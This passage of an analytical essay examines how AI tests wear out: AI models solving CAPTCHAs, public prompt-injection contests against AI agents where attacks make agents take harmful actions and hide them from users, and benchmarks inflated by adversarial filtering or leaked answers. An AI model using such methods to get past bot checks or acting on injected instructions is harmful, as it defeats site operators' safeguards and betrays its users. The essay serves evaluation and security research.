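The percentages measure different things, so they don't form a single trend. Halligan's figure covers many kinds of puzzle besides grids, and the last row counts whole sessions, in which a solver may attempt up to 20 puzzles. The last column, however, shows a change in how much solvers relied on special training. The 2021 classifier had special training and still did worse than most ready-made services. In 2024, Plesner and colleagues solved the nine-photo puzzles with a model trained on about 14,000 labelled images, and the sixteen-square ones with a ready-made model. In 2026, a solver needed no special training for either kind.

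Special training may thus have brought the defeat of the nine-photo grid forward by about two years, or possibly less. CLIP was already available in 2021, when Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tried it on cloaked faces, so somebody might have beaten the grids with a general model well before 2024.

CLIP solves puzzles with a method that has little to do with CAPTCHAs. The program scores how well each photo matches the phrase "a photo of a fire hydrant" and how well it matches "a photo of something else", then selects the photo if the first score is higher by some margin. Sivakorn and Gottlieb chose the margin using 662 puzzles they had collected and labelled by hand, so the method gained a little from past CAPTCHAs, but a single number can hold little of the information in those puzzles.

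Under strict scoring, CLIP solved only 58% of the nine-photo puzzles, and OWLv2 solved 43.5% of the sixteen-square ones. The live system accepts somewhat looser answers because people also disagree about whether a motorcycle includes its rider. It also lets visitors try again. Successful sessions took a median of three puzzles and 57 seconds on an ordinary laptop.

Sivakorn and Gottlieb blame the failures on Google's suspicion of the visitor, not on misread pictures, but their figures suggest that misreading mattered too. One of the 218 sessions with only nine-photo puzzles failed, compared with about 14% of sessions in which at least half of the puzzles, but not all, had sixteen squares. Google had the same reasons to suspect the solver in both groups.

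They also tried a general-purpose model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, with instructions in plain English. It solved 95.5% of the nine-photo puzzles and 50.5% of the others, but took 38 and 84 seconds on average, and some live sessions expired before it finished. A time limit can still stop a model that can solve the puzzles, at least until models get faster.

### Newer puzzles and the benchmarks made from them

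In other CAPTCHAs, visitors drag a piece into place, turn an object the right way up, or add up the dots on several dice. *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025) turned puzzles like these into a public benchmark to let developers measure whether AI agents could get past them. At the time, the best agents did far worse than people.

Some of the later improvement came from changing the software around the models. *CaptchaAgent* (2026) kept the same models but used different software to convert the puzzle into a structured form and check each step. Scores rose by 21 to 26 points, to a best of 46.8%. Anyone who saw only the scores might mistake this for the effect of a better model or of training on the benchmark.

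In *CaptchaArena*, published 16 months after the benchmark, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) used the benchmark's 20 types of puzzle as a template for training data. They made 50,000 new puzzles and checked each solution in a real browser. They then trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that anyone can download, on 12,000 of them. Its success rate on puzzles it had not seen rose from 11.4% to 70.5%, compared with 94.1% for people. The new puzzles rule out simple memorisation, so this is hardening against known methods.

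However, the jump of 59 points overstates how much the model learned about the puzzles. Before training, it solved 56.6% of the puzzles in the four types that submit automatically, but almost none in the sixteen types that end with a button, which it mostly failed to press. Zhang and colleagues also left the part of the model that processes images unchanged, so training can't have directly improved that part. Three general-purpose models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic scored between 49.4% and 69.2% on the same puzzles, not far behind the trained model.

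*CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents* (2026) found a larger advantage from specialised training. Training raised a mid-sized open model's score from 39.3% to 84.2%, compared with 56.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. But it covered only seven types of puzzle, and Zhang and colleagues note that the trained models did worse than their untrained versions on some other types. General progress would be unlikely to produce that pattern.

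*UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026) provides the widest comparison. It describes UI-Venus-2, a model trained to operate phones and computers. The model's developers wrote programs that generate 70 types of CAPTCHA and trained the model on the output. The table gives the percentage of puzzles that three models solved at the first attempt: the smaller version of UI-Venus-2, the model its developers started from, and the best general-purpose model they tested.

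| Benchmark | Starting model | UI-Venus-2 (small) | Best general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|---|
| VenusBench-CAPTCHA | 28.3 | 78.1 | 53.0 |
| MCA-Bench | 30.4 | 75.7 | 51.7 |
| NextGen-CAPTCHAs | 2.8 | 47.6 | 20.4 |
| Spatial-CAPTCHA-Bench | 4.9 | 42.8 | 43.8 |
| Open CaptchaWorld | 36.4 | 50.7 | 55.6 |

Training helped on all five benchmarks, though some of the gain must have come from the model's other practice at using computers. The trained model was well ahead of every general-purpose model on the first three benchmarks, but the best general-purpose model matched or beat it on the last two, so puzzles like those would probably have become about as weak a defence without any special training. The developers wrote the first benchmark and chose which types of puzzle to keep from two of the others, which may have favoured their model. But makers of general-purpose models seldom list their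 training data, and training on CAPTCHAs could also have raised some of the scores in the right-hand column.

The UI-Venus-2 developers generated their CAPTCHA training examples with programs, so they did not need to collect real ones. For each type of CAPTCHA, a program sets the answer first and then draws a matching puzzle, so every example is labelled. Because a CAPTCHA is a program, anyone who copies its design can generate unlimited training data. A solver can still learn the method even though the random choices in each puzzle prevent it from memorising answers.

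Scores for general-purpose models depend heavily on how testers set up the task. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90% of the puzzles that Song and colleagues gave it on clean web pages, but only 3% to 26% on the five benchmarks in the UI-Venus-2 report. The puzzles were different, but a gap this wide probably also reflects how each group had the model click and drag. Strong models can still fail at simple puzzles. *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026) describes an incident from an Anthropic security report in which one of the company's most powerful models had to pick the odd shape out of a group, and went over the same images repeatedly until the puzzle expired.

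### Solvers that label their own training data

CAPTCHA solvers can also combine special training with general progress in AI. *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a solver that pairs a fast image detector trained on CAPTCHAs with a slower general-purpose model. The detector answers when it is confident and otherwise passes the puzzle to the general model. According to the abstract in Schneier's *Training AIs to Solve CAPTCHAs* (2026), each of the general model's answers becomes a training label for the detector. The detector typically learned a new kind of puzzle after one or two encounters, with no human help, and the whole system solved 85.4% of puzzles in 16 categories.

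The researchers also tested how the CAPTCHA's operator could respond. Because they had released the detector publicly, the operator could make small changes to the images that cut its accuracy to zero. These changes didn't work against the general model, so the detector could be trained on that model's labels to handle the altered images. In a simulated year in which the operator made new alterations every month, the solver recovered each time. A general model that was right only about 70% of the time worked as well for this as one that was always right.

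This weakens the advantage websites get from moving last, because a site doesn't stay ahead for long if a solver can learn a new test in a couple of encounters. But the simulation tested only image changes aimed at the detector. A site operator could also look for changes that fool the general model, and the detector would then learn from wrong labels.

### Scoring the visitor

Many sites now rely less on puzzles than on what they can observe about the visitor. reCAPTCHA v3 normally shows no puzzle. It monitors behaviour in the background and gives each visitor a score from 0.0 (highly suspicious) to 1.0 (very likely human), and the site's owner decides what score is good enough. The v2 checkbox also uses the visitor's browser, cookies and browsing history, and Plesner and colleagues found signs that it relies heavily on cookies and history. They found no significant difference between the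 number of puzzles that people and bots had to solve, which suggests that the pictures did little to distinguish people from bots.

This system is no longer a CAPTCHA by the 2003 definition, because its workings are not public. The secrecy helps the operator, since a solver's developer can't generate labelled examples by copying the design, and the operator can change the scoring without announcing it. But visitors lose privacy. Someone with a fresh browser and no Google account looks much like a bot to the system and gets more puzzles.

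Bots have passed behavioural checks too. *Dazed & Confused* describes an attack that got through the reCAPTCHA v2 checkbox every time, in 1.4 seconds on average, and could do so 52,000 to 59,000 times a day from a single internet address. The attack didn't involve recognising pictures, so its success didn't depend on better vision models.

Song and colleagues tested general-purpose models on puzzles where a correct answer counted only if the clicks and drags behind it looked like a plausible way of solving the puzzle. On the same eight types of puzzle, the success rate of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 88% when only the answer was checked to 24% when the process was checked too. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did best under the stricter test, at 45%. Checking the process is therefore a much stronger obstacle than the puzzle alone, at least for models that nobody has trained to pass such checks.

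This defence may not last. The checks were simplified rules in a simulator, and a developer could train a model on recordings of people's mouse movements. Sivakorn and Gottlieb's solver already imitates human mouse movements and hides the browser's sign that a program is controlling it. With those measures and two free image models, the solver passed 92.6% of sessions on the real system.

Behavioural scoring also still depends on the old puzzles, because a site may fall back on a picture grid when reCAPTCHA v3's score is inconclusive. A bot that can solve the grid can therefore get through with an inconclusive score.

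## Public contests to break language models

Developers of language models sponsor public contests in which they pay strangers to find attacks on their models, so that they can fix the weaknesses. Websites, by contrast, keep their scoring of visitors secret, partly so that nobody can train a bot against it. The attack success rates that developers report have fallen a long way since these contests began. It's unclear how much of the fall comes from training on contest attacks, because models also improve in other ways and the attacks in a fixed test become outdated.

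Most of the public data come from Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh company that tests models for their developers and runs contests on a platform called the Arena. Gray Swan says that 631 people made 100,000 attempts to break 25 models in its first contest, held in September and October 2024 with $40,000 in prizes. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, recalled that contestants broke the easiest models within minutes and the hardest usually within about a day, as Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*.

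### How a contest becomes a test

Gray Swan's later contests target AI agents, and they turn attacks into a test score in roughly this way:

1. The organisers write scenarios. Each gives an agent a job, some simulated tools and a harmful action that participants should make it take.
2. Participants pick a scenario and a model whose name the organisers have hidden. They try attacks through a web page and see the agent's response at once.
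3. A participant who thinks an attack has worked submits it, and an automated judge decides.
4. After the contest, the organisers select some of the successful attacks. This selection becomes the benchmark.
5. The organisers run the benchmark on other models, including new ones, and developers quote the results when they release a model.
6. The organisers may also give the attacks to developers, who can train on them.

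The last step can spoil the one before it, because a developer can raise its score by training on the benchmark's attacks.

### The 2025 contest

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the largest of these contests for which Gray Swan has published full results. Gray Swan ran it with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios. In one scenario, the model acted as a medical clerk that was not allowed to reveal other patients' records. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model broke its rules repeatedly in every scenario.

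That is a success rate of about 3.4%, but the paper's own average is 12.7%, because it counts user sessions instead of single attempts. *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025), a talk by a Gray Swan researcher, gives a rate of one violation in every 25 chats, or 4%. Comparing contests therefore requires checking what each one counted. The paper's rate was 27.1% when participants hid instructions in material the agent would read, and 5.7% when they typed to the agent directly.

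Some contests measure the players instead of the models. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analyses a ten-day contest run by the security companies HackerOne and Hack The Box. About 98% of active players solved the first of 11 tasks, and 34% solved the last, which had several layers of protection. But the researchers counted players as active only if they had succeeded at least once. Of all 504 registrants, 42% solved the first task.

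Gray Swan's 2025 contest had $171,800 in prizes, and its sponsors included UK AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of the money rewarded successful attacks, but Gray Swan also set aside $10,000 for people who caught a model refusing a harmless request. This is a useful check because a developer can lower a model's attack success rate simply by making it refuse more.

To build the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark, the organisers filtered the successful attacks with a stricter automated judge and took up to five for each pairing of a scenario with a model. This gave 4,700 attacks out of a possible 4,840 (44 scenarios × 22 models × 5). They ran the benchmark on 19 models, two of which had not been in the contest. A single attack was enough to make a model break its rules in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, and ten attacks were enough in almost all scenarios for most models. These rates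 are far higher than the contest's because the benchmark leaves out the 1.7 million attempts that failed.

The paper announces a plan to release the "test cases" but keep the leaderboard private, to hinder misuse and to stop developers from overfitting to known attacks. It prints a few example attacks. The plan doesn't specify whether the test cases would include all 4,700 attacks or only the scenarios.

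### Who receives the attacks

Gray Swan was more specific about its next contest, held in late 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if it caused the harmful action and left no sign of it in the agent's final message to the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

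From these successes, the organisers selected 2,679 attacks for a new benchmark and divided access to them:

| Who | What they receive |
|---|---|
| The public | The testing software and 95 attacks |
| Each developer that took part | All attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, which anyone can download |
| UK AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI | Everything |

All 95 public attacks worked on Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and failed on every closed model in the contest. Publishing them therefore gives criminals little to use against the closed models and those models' developers little to train on.

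The benchmark includes 44 attacks that broke Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, and these worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks taken from Qwen worked on Opus 4.5. With 44 attacks, the percentages are rough (a standard error of 6 to 8 points), but the gap is too large to be chance. Under the rule for developers, the attacks that every developer receives are mostly ones that a strong model already resists, while only Anthropic and the two governments receive the ones other developers would probably learn the most from.

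Dziemian and colleagues, who include staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, write that the organisers share the data "to support robustness research". This phrase could mean training models on the attacks, testing models with them, or both. CAISI says in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that it will use its copy to improve its own measurements and advise on future contests.

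No developer appears to have said publicly whether it trains on contest attacks. The closest statement is in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection AI, an American developer, which says the company co-sponsors a contest to "promote improvements to future models and safeguards". A company that pays for attacks on its own model has an obvious reason to train on them, but it also has a reason to hold some back to test whether the training worked.

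### The Arena in October 2026

Gray Swan launched Indirect Prompt Injection Black, the contest that Reflection co-sponsors, on 20 October 2026, together with a redesigned Arena. By then the company had repeated its late-2025 contest at least five times, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*. The new contest offered $300,000 in prizes, the most Gray Swan has put up. Kahn names Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection as the sponsors. The contest ran for three weeks, with new scenarios each week, and used the kind of agent software that companies deploy. If Gray Swan kept the terms of 2025, each sponsor will receive the attacks on its own models, and the two government institutes will receive all the attacks.

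All models on Gray Swan's public Arena have their safeguards switched on. Gray Swan also runs private contests for developers, sometimes on models without safeguards, and participants in these contests sign non-disclosure agreements. The public record therefore leaves out an unknown share of the attacks that developers could train on.

Fredrikson told Kahn that fewer people can now take part usefully, because attacking an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. The top performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. This shift makes contest results harder to compare over time, since a lower success rate in 2026 could partly reflect harder scenarios or different participants. Skill also matters a great deal within a single contest. In the late-2025 contest, one participant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.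 Without those attacks, several models might have looked noticeably safer.

### Reported rates since 2024

A *prompt injection rate* is the attack success rate for prompt injection, usually quoted by developers as the chance that an attacker succeeds within a given number of tries. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) found in the November update to the *International AI Safety Report* that reported rates had been "falling slightly over time", though attackers with ten tries still succeeded about half the time.

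Those figures cover major models released between April 2024 and July 2025 and are based on the 2025 contest. Many of the older models were targets in that contest, so the test included attacks written specifically to beat them. The newest models came out too late to be targets. This alone would make the newer models look better, so some of the slight decline may not be real.

A 50% success rate within ten tries would mean about 7% per try if every try had the same independent chance. That assumption can be far off. According to VentureBeat's account of Anthropic's February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, when the model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, one attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time and 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. If the tries had been independent, 200 would have been practically certain to succeed. Evidently, almost every attack fails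 in some situations, while attacks succeed quickly in others. In a coding setting, none of the attempts against the same model succeeded.

The ART benchmark became too easy soon afterwards. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, reports an attack success rate for that model of 0.1% with one try and close to zero even with 100, compared with about 18% with one try for Opus 4.6. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026, it reported using a new benchmark.

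Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, gives results on 1,804 attacks from Gray Swan's contests in the first half of 2026. It also reports a separate coding test with Shade, a Gray Swan program that learns to attack. Gray Swan trains Shade against earlier Claude models on 40 scenarios, then gives it 200 attempts at each scenario against the new model. The table gives both sets of results for the model without Anthropic's extra protections against prompt injection.

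| Model | Contest attacks, 1 try | Contest attacks, 10 tries | Contest attacks, 15 tries | Shade, share of attempts | Shade, scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% | 9.70% | 31 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% | 2.68% | 27 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |

The contest attacks had a 9.2% success rate within 15 tries against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from a developer other than Anthropic, and between 24% and 53% against most of the other developers' models. The 2025 finding that about half of attacks succeed within ten tries may therefore still be roughly right for some developers' models, but it is far too high for Anthropic's.

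General progress doesn't explain such a wide gap well, since the developers' models differ much less in ability than in robustness. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success rates with scores on a hard science test and found a correlation of only −0.31. With 13 models, the true figure could be anywhere from about −0.7 to +0.3, so greater ability may still help somewhat. But Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on the science test, and attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often as attacks on Kimi. The most likely explanation is that some developers have worked harder on prompt injection, whether or not they used the contest attacks to do so.

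### Contest attacks and new attacks

In the table, Fable 5.1 did best on the contest attacks, but Shade succeeded against it more than three times as often as against Opus 5. Fifteen tries broke Fable 5.1 only 0.3% of the time in the contest benchmark's coding scenarios, whereas Shade broke it on 9.26% of single attempts.

This could be because Fable 5.1 had learned to resist contest attacks in particular, but other explanations are equally plausible. Shade used different scenarios and had practised on them, while the contest attackers had not practised on Fable 5.1. Anthropic calls the Shade test deliberately permissive, because real attackers rarely know the exact task and risk detection if they keep trying. It also warns that fixed sets of known attacks "can provide a false sense of security", a point Zou had made in December 2025.

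A model's score against an adaptive attacker also depends on the attacker. In June 2026, Anthropic put the success rate of adaptive attacks on Fable 5 in coding at 0.41%, according to Digital Applied (2026). By September, the figure for the same model was 9.70%. The testing conditions had changed, and Gray Swan may have trained a better attacker, so it is unlikely that the model itself had become 24 times weaker.

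Rerunning old attacks on a new model can also mislead because, as with any test built from a model's failures, even an unchanged model can seem to have improved. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated attacks on the same models those attacks had beaten, many failed. The success rate on the Claude and GPT models was at least 50% but well short of 100%. Developers might have quietly patched some of the closed models, but attacks failed at a similar rate on Qwen, whose weights don't change after release, so chance is the more likely cause.

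A fair comparison reruns the same attacks on the old and new models. Dziemian and colleagues did this with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had been in the contest, and Gemini 3 Pro, which had not. The attacks worked 45% of the time on the older model and 16% on the newer one. Some of the 2,679 attacks, at most 369 (nine for each of 41 scenarios), were tailored to the older model. Even if all 369 had worked again, the older model would still have failed on 36% of the rest. So the improvement is real, though the comparison can't show whether it came from general progress or from training against prompt injection.

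Anthropic deals with the tailoring problem by leaving out models that contestants had targeted. This makes the comparison between models fairer, but if a model was released after a contest, its developer could have trained it on that contest's attacks. Fable 5.1's training data run to June 2026, which is also when the period covered by the benchmark's attacks ends.

Anthropic used attacks first developed against Claude Opus 4.7 to test agents that use a web browser. The attacks still worked on newer models when the extra safeguards were off.

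### Patches that nobody announces

Rando and colleagues argue that outsiders can't measure progress on closed models at all, because developers patch them silently. Suppose researchers publish an attack that works 60% of the time in March, and another group finds in June that it works 5% of the time. The developer may have blocked that one attack with a filter, trained the model more broadly, or replaced it with a better one. Unless the developer announces the change, the second group can't tell which happened. It also can't compare a new attack fairly with the old one, because the 60% was measured on a system that no longer exists.

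Rando and colleagues accept that the patches protect users but object to their effect on the evidence. A closed service may also have filters before and after the model, and a change to any of them can alter the result.

For the tests behind Anthropic's September figures, the company required Gray Swan to keep its classifiers switched on. These programs watch for dangerous requests about subjects such as hacking, and they can pass a request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. They did so in 23% of the runs for Fable 5.1 and 60% of those for Fable 5, so Fable 5's score partly reflects the older model's responses. Anthropic disclosed this use of the older model and found that it made little difference to robustness. For other developers' models, the company could say only that their public services "may or may not include additional safeguards".

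Even a tester who works closely with the developer can miss a change in default settings. Anthropic changed a default in its API so that its latest models would reason at length before answering unless told otherwise. Gray Swan didn't notice at first, and earlier reports labelled some results "without thinking" although the models had reasoned before answering.

Rando and colleagues also distrust language models as judges of whether an attack worked. A developer whose filter resembles the judge could score almost perfectly and still fail wherever the judge is wrong. Gray Swan's late-2025 contest largely avoids this problem, because in 39 of the 41 scenarios an ordinary program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. A language model judged only what the program did not check, such as whether the agent had kept quiet about the action.

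Contest organisers can't stop developers from silently patching their models, but they can record which version each attack beat and rerun attacks while that version is still available. Gray Swan gives a developer the attacks on its own models but not those on its rivals' closed models, so the attacks on rivals can serve as a held-out set. With those records, CAISI and UK AISI, which have both sets, could measure how far the success rate on each falls when the developer releases its next model. That would be a better test than anyone appears to have published.

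If the success rate fell much more on attacks the developer had received than on other attacks, that would suggest narrow training on them. Similar falls could come from either general progress or broader hardening. A difference might be hard to see if contestants had reused the same attack on several models. Claude Opus 4.5 failed on only about 67 of the 2,679 attacks when the organisers reran them, so a difference would also be hard to measure for that model. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on about 1,200, which should be enough to measure one.

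## Public question sets built to make AI fail

Contest organisers turn successful attacks into a test after the contest, whereas makers of adversarial benchmarks start by looking for questions that models fail. They usually publish at least some of these questions with the answers. Most use *adversarial filtering*, which means trying each candidate question on current models and keeping only the ones those models get wrong.

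### Early filtered tests

Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues built *HellaSwag* (2019) this way. It asks a model to choose the real continuation of a short description from four endings, three of them machine-written. The researchers chose the wrong endings in a loop:

1. A language model writes many wrong endings for each description.
2. The researchers train a second model, on part of the collection, to tell real endings from machine-written ones.
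3. In the rest of the collection, they replace the wrong endings that the second model spots easily with ones it finds harder.
4. They divide the collection differently and repeat.

On HellaSwag, a 2019 set of questions that ask for the right ending to a short passage, people scored above 95% and the best model tested scored below 48%. In 2023 OpenAI reported 95.3% for GPT-4. By then the questions had been public for four years, along with about 40,000 training examples, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from general progress.

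In *Adversarial NLI* (2020), Nie, Williams and colleagues had people read a passage and write a statement that a model would wrongly classify as true, false or undecided. The researchers ran three rounds, each against a stronger model. One model scored about 20% on the third round's test before training on examples from that round, and 44% afterwards. Random guessing would have scored 33%. The first score was lower than that only because the writers had kept statements that fooled very similar models, so some of the 24-point gain is an effect of how the researchers chose the items.

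### A rise without progress

For example, suppose a model never answers 400 of 1,000 candidate questions correctly and has an even chance of answering each of the other 600 correctly. The makers test the model once on every question and keep the 700 it gets wrong. It had an even chance on 300 of those, so it will get about 150 right if it takes the test again.

A later model has a 10% chance on each of the 400 hard questions and a 75% chance on the others.

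| | All 1,000 candidates | The 700 kept |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, during selection | 30% | 0% |
| Old model, second attempt | 30% | 21.4% |
| Later model | 49% | 37.9% |

The later model scores 38 points above the score at selection, but the old model would have gained 21 of those points just by trying again. The real improvement on these questions is about 16 points. A stricter filter reduces the problem. If the makers run the old model on each question four times and drop any it ever gets right, only about 38 of the 600 questions it had an even chance of getting right remain, and it scores about 4% on its second test.

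### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) started with 3,000 expert questions and was later cut to 2,500. The University of Sydney attributes the low scores at launch to adversarial filtering. On Scale AI's leaderboard, *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* (2025), one model scored 18.8% in April 2025 and the other 20 scored between 3% and 9%. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* later reported 48.4% for Gemini 3, which Google has since replaced with Gemini 4.

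Selection probably accounts for only a few points of that rise, because most models from early 2025 stayed below 10% even on fresh attempts. Exposure is harder to rule out. The public questions come with answers. The makers ask developers not to train on them, and keep a private set to catch models that have memorised the public one. A developer could get around both measures by paying experts to write new questions in the same style. That would raise scores on the private set too and look like general progress.

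### The ARC Prize

The organisers of the ARC Prize, a contest that opened in 2024 with more than $1 million in prizes, allow training on the public part of their test. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. François Chollet published the first version in 2019, with 800 public puzzles and others kept hidden.

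In 2024 OpenAI's GPT-4o solved about 5% of these puzzles. That December, a preview of the company's o3 model solved 75.7% of a hidden set. Chollet reported that OpenAI had trained this version on three-quarters of the public training puzzles, and that nobody had yet tested a version without that training. The hidden puzzles rule out memorised answers, but a model can still learn the format from public examples, as with the CAPTCHA benchmarks.

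The organisers released a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025, and leading models at first solved only a few per cent of it. In February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6%. While testing an earlier Gemini 3 model, the organisers had noticed that its reasoning used ARC's standard number code for colours, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the contest. The model had evidently been trained on a good deal of ARC material, though Google may not have included it on purpose. In March 2026 the organisers moved on to small interactive games with unexplained rules, on which leading models at first scored below 1%.

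The steep score rises on the first two versions therefore came after at least some exposure to the format. Nobody has published a comparison with an otherwise identical model that had never seen an ARC puzzle, so we don't know how much the exposure contributed.

### Humanity's First Exam

Google DeepMind's newest benchmark consists of questions that are easy for people. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, collected popular social media posts about models' elementary mistakes and sorted them by the skill involved. They then wrote new questions for each skill, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture are not steaming. In May and June 2026 they tried each question four times on each of five models and kept it only if at least one answer was wrong. The finished set has 544 prompts, in families of four similar ones.

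In November the five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the prompts in a family, the five averaged 85.8%.

The first figure doesn't mean that models learned to answer these questions in six months, because a filter like this keeps many questions that models usually get right. Suppose all five models in the filter already got a question right 90% of the time. If their 20 tries were independent, there would still be an 88% chance of at least one mistake, which is enough for the question to pass this part of the filter. Such a filter suits a test of reliability, but it makes a high score on a single try unsurprising.

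Kelly and colleagues published about a fifth of the prompts and kept the rest hidden. Comparing scores on the two parts would normally expose memorisation, but these scores are already close to the maximum. A model that gets 97% of the hidden prompts right and has memorised every public one would score only 3 points higher on the public part, and with about 109 public prompts, the standard error on that difference is nearly 2 points. Memorisation could raise the consistency score by more, but the public part has only about 27 families.

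Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. Memorising a few pictures would not fix this weakness. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, describes Google's three-week public competition, with $50,000 in prizes for tasks that still defeat leading models. Like the sponsors of attack contests, Google develops models and can learn from what people submit.

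### Answers in the training data

The best evidence of exposure comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark whose makers did not filter out problems that models could solve. It consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model reads a description of each problem and has to write a fix that passes tests it can't see. The original fixes and the projects' release notes are public.

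OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons, one of which is that many of the tests are faulty. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. For example, some tests accepted a fix only if it used a function name that the problem description never mentioned.

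The other reason is that some of the answers were in the models' training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called edit_only, which wasn't specified in the description but appeared in the model's reasoning, recalled from the project's release notes. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem in the set. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Google's model did so for one problem when given only its identification number.

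The two reasons are connected, because passing a faulty test can reveal that a model has seen the answers. About 82 problems, or 16% of the set, are flawed. If no honest solution could pass them, a model that had not seen the answers could score at most about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%. Some of the flawed problems are only extremely difficult, so a model could exceed 84% without having seen the answers, but a score far above that would be hard to explain by skill alone.

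OpenAI does not estimate how many points models gained from having seen the fixes. A model that can recite some fixes might have solved those problems without them, and OpenAI chose the three models it questioned partly because they were not reasoning models. The exposure was probably accidental in most cases, since many developers train on public code, which includes these fixes. OpenAI recommends another set, SWE-bench Pro, where the same questioning revealed fewer and milder cases of exposure.

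### Tests that stayed private

Keeping a test private does not necessarily make it last much longer, which suggests that publication is not the main reason tests fail. Anthropic's unpublished test for hiring performance engineers lasted about a year and a half. In *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, Hume describes how it failed. Applicants had four hours to speed up a program on a simulated chip and could use AI. More than 1,000 people took the test. By May 2025, most of them would have done better by handing the whole task to a Claude model, and Claude Opus 4 then beat almost all of them within the time limit.

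Hume, who designed the test, found where Opus 4 began to struggle and started a second version from that point, with a two-hour limit. This adversarial filtering against a single model worked for several months. Claude Opus 4.5 then passed in under an hour and matched the best human result after two hours.

Hume's first replacement, based on a difficult problem about moving data around a chip's memory, also failed, because Opus 4.5 solved it when given longer to think. Hume attributes this to the model's training data, since many engineers have struggled with the same problem. The replacement that worked is a set of puzzles in a tiny, unusual programming language, and it resembles the actual job much less.

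Some applicants may have posted their solutions to the original test, but general progress is a more plausible explanation. Claude models had also beaten a live interview question that Hume wrote to depend more on reasoning than on knowledge.

Anthropic has released the original test as an open challenge, because people with unlimited time could still beat its models. At launch, Opus 4.5 got the program to run in 1,487 clock cycles, where fewer is better. It later reached 1,363 after Anthropic improved the software around it, so a new record doesn't require a new model. People can now post solutions that later models might train on. If those models improve much faster on the public test than on the private puzzles, publication would be one plausible cause.

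AI models beat another private test even faster. It used *cyber ranges*, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an earlier, easier range at the UK AI Security Institute, in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute then built harder ones. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into the hardest of these in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs.

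The designers had not planted a way into this network, so there was no intended solution to leak. The conditions did favour the models. The institute had switched off their safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start and that no security team was watching. Even so, memorisation can't explain the result, and hardening against this particular range is very unlikely. OpenAI may well have trained the models on hacking in general, using the many software flaws that are already public, and a test's makers can't prevent that by keeping their own test secret.

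### Pelicans on bicycles

Simon Willison, a programmer who reviews new models, asks each one to draw a pelican riding a bicycle as an SVG, a picture written in code. The test became famous, and people kept asking whether developers train for it. In *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?*, Willison (2025) argued that developers who did would get caught. If a model drew an excellent pelican on a bicycle but did noticeably worse with other animals and vehicles, the cause would be obvious. Models also still drew the pelicans badly at the time, and an OpenAI employee had denied training for them.

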